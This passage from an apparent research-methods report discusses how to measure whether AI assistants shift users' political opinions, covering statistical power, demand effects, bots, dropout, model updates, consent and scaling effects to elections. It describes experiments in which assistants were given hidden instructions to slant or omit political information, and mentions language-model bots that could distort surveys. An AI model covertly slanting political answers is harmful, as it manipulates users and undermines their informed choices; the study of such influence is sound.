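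Velez and colleagues had six earlier measurements of each person's opinion. Their main comparison had 2,566 people and a standard error of 0.018, when groups of that size would normally give about 0.04. The earlier measurements therefore improved precision about as much as having four or five times as many participants would have. Even then, a two-sided test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 but less than a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.034.

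With r = 0.7, the factorial experiment would need about 6,400 people in total to detect an effect of 0.05 for each of the four channels. Testing whether two channels reinforce each other would take four times as many people for an interaction of the same size, because researchers have to compare two differences.

Encouragement designs need many more participants. If encouragement changed the habits of a quarter of participants and moved their opinions by 0.10 standard deviations, the intention-to-treat effect would be only 0.025. Detecting that takes about 25,000 people per group, or 4,800 with an earlier measure of opinion that correlates with the later one at r = 0.9. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 people in three groups. With 200 to 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect effects of about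 0.23 to 0.28 without an earlier measure, or 0.10 to 0.12 with one at r = 0.9. It could find a large effect of regular use but would probably miss a small one.

A convincing null result requires slightly more people than a positive one. If the true effect is zero, showing that it lies within 0.05 of zero takes about 17.1 / 0.05² = 6,850 people per group, before the reduction from using earlier measures.

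### Demand effects, bots, dropout and model updates

Participants who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* asked the same attitude questions immediately before and after the treatment, which gives precise results but makes the purpose easy to guess. Asking the first set of questions a week or more earlier keeps most of the precision and makes people less likely to remember their answers. A cover story can also help. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) told participants they were contributing diverse opinions for AI training. These demand effects cancel between groups only if both groups are equally likely to guess the purpose, which is another reason to check that readers see no stance.

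Bots can distort results in either direction. If 10% of respondents were bots that answered at random, the measured effect would shrink by 10%, and researchers would need about 23% more respondents to detect it. Bots that use a language model to read the treatment are more worrying. In an earlier experiment, simulated readers reacted strongly to milder wording but real readers did not, so a few such bots could create a false effect. Velez and colleagues emailed single-use codes to people on state voter files, which makes it harder for bots to enrol. But fewer than one in 1,000 people invited enrolled, and about 52% of those randomised were Democrats, compared with 39% of voters on the files.

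Dropout matters most when it differs between groups. Chatbot experiments often require a minimum conversation length, such as the three exchanges in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). People who dislike what the chatbot says may quit before reaching that minimum. Researchers should send the final survey to everyone they randomised, including those who quit. In the basic income experiment, about 81% of each group completed the final survey, and respondents had similar characteristics in every group.

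Companies can also change their models during a study. During the 2024 US campaign, researchers at MIT asked a dozen models thousands of questions almost every day, and Kulp reported that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time. In short experiments, researchers can use one fixed version of a model. They can't do this when participants use their own accounts, so they should also send the same test questions every day and score the answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends this kind of repeated testing to detect changes that companies don't disclose.

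An update that reaches every group at once keeps the comparison fair, but the result becomes an average over two versions of the assistant. The same applies to the features that Velez and colleagues added midway, which were identical for everyone but were chosen to create opportunities to apply the treatment.

### Consent and debriefing

Researchers studying hidden influence can't tell participants exactly what to look for, because people who are watching for it might respond differently. They can still tell participants that they may see persuasive or incomplete political information, and let them leave at any time. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information, and ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from further review.

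Debriefing works unusually well for omission, because researchers can supply what was missing. Each participant would see the balanced answer and an explanation of how theirs differed. In a long study, debriefing has to wait until the last follow-up, so some people might vote while still influenced by a slanted answer. Researchers can reduce that risk by removing slant from default answers instead of adding any, by using topics that aren't on the ballot, or by finishing the study well before an election.

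Conversation logs also raise a privacy problem, because people tell assistants about their health, their work and other people who never agreed to take part. The six-month proposal would store only the topics of conversations unless participants gave separate consent. Researchers can study agenda-setting from topics alone, but they need information about the answers to study omission or order. For that, software on the participant's device could score the political answers and send the researchers only the scores.

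### Whether effects last and accumulate

A small effect matters more if it lasts. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that either argued for its mental health benefits or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, and the last figure could have been due to chance. The researchers had not preregistered this test, and the one-sided assistant had instructions to persuade, but few other studies have tracked for so long how the effects of talking to an assistant fade.

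Regular use might renew an effect before it fades. Suppose each week's answers shift opinion by e, and a share k of the accumulated shift survives to the next week. The total then approaches:

Long-run shift = e / (1 − k)

A fall from 0.17 to 0.10 in three weeks means k was about 0.84. At that rate, a weekly shift of 0.01 would level off at about 0.06. If only half of the shift survived each week, it would level off at 0.02. The formula assumes that an argument works as well the tenth time as the first, so it probably overestimates the total shift. In the basic income experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, but most participants heard the argument too rarely for this to be a strong test. The panel and the account experiment should therefore include follow-ups after the treatment ends, regardless of the first results. Velez and colleagues cancelled theirs because the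 initial effect was so small, and therefore couldn't measure how long it lasted.

### From small effects to millions of users

When people argue, as they often do, that a tiny effect is important because an assistant has millions of users, they need to multiply the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a ballot proposal and estimated that the hidden instruction shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. For 10 million users, that would be 100,000 votes, with an interval from 160,000 votes in the opposite direction to 370,000 in the intended one.

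The calculation also requires the number of people who receive political answers. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75%. These are shares of conversations, and a few enthusiasts could account for many of the political ones, so researchers need to know how many different people ask and whether they are undecided or already committed.

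To estimate the effect on an election, researchers also need to know how often answers lean each way, what users would have read otherwise, and how much of the effect lasts until election day. Suppose 10 million people ask an assistant about an election, and a slanted answer shifts their vote by 0.5 percentage points compared with the web page they would otherwise have read. If every answer leaned the same way and the effect never faded, the shift would be 50,000 votes. If 60% of answers leaned one way and 40% the other, and half of the effect faded, it would be 5,000 votes (10 million × 0.2 × 0.005 × 0.5). If answers leaned toward each user's own politics, the shifts might largely cancel out.

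Five thousand votes would rarely change anything if they were spread across a whole country, but they could decide a close local race. Researchers can't tell from average effects in national samples whether that is likely, because users in one district may ask different questions and get answers with a different slant. They would need to audit the answers voters in that district get and measure how those voters respond.
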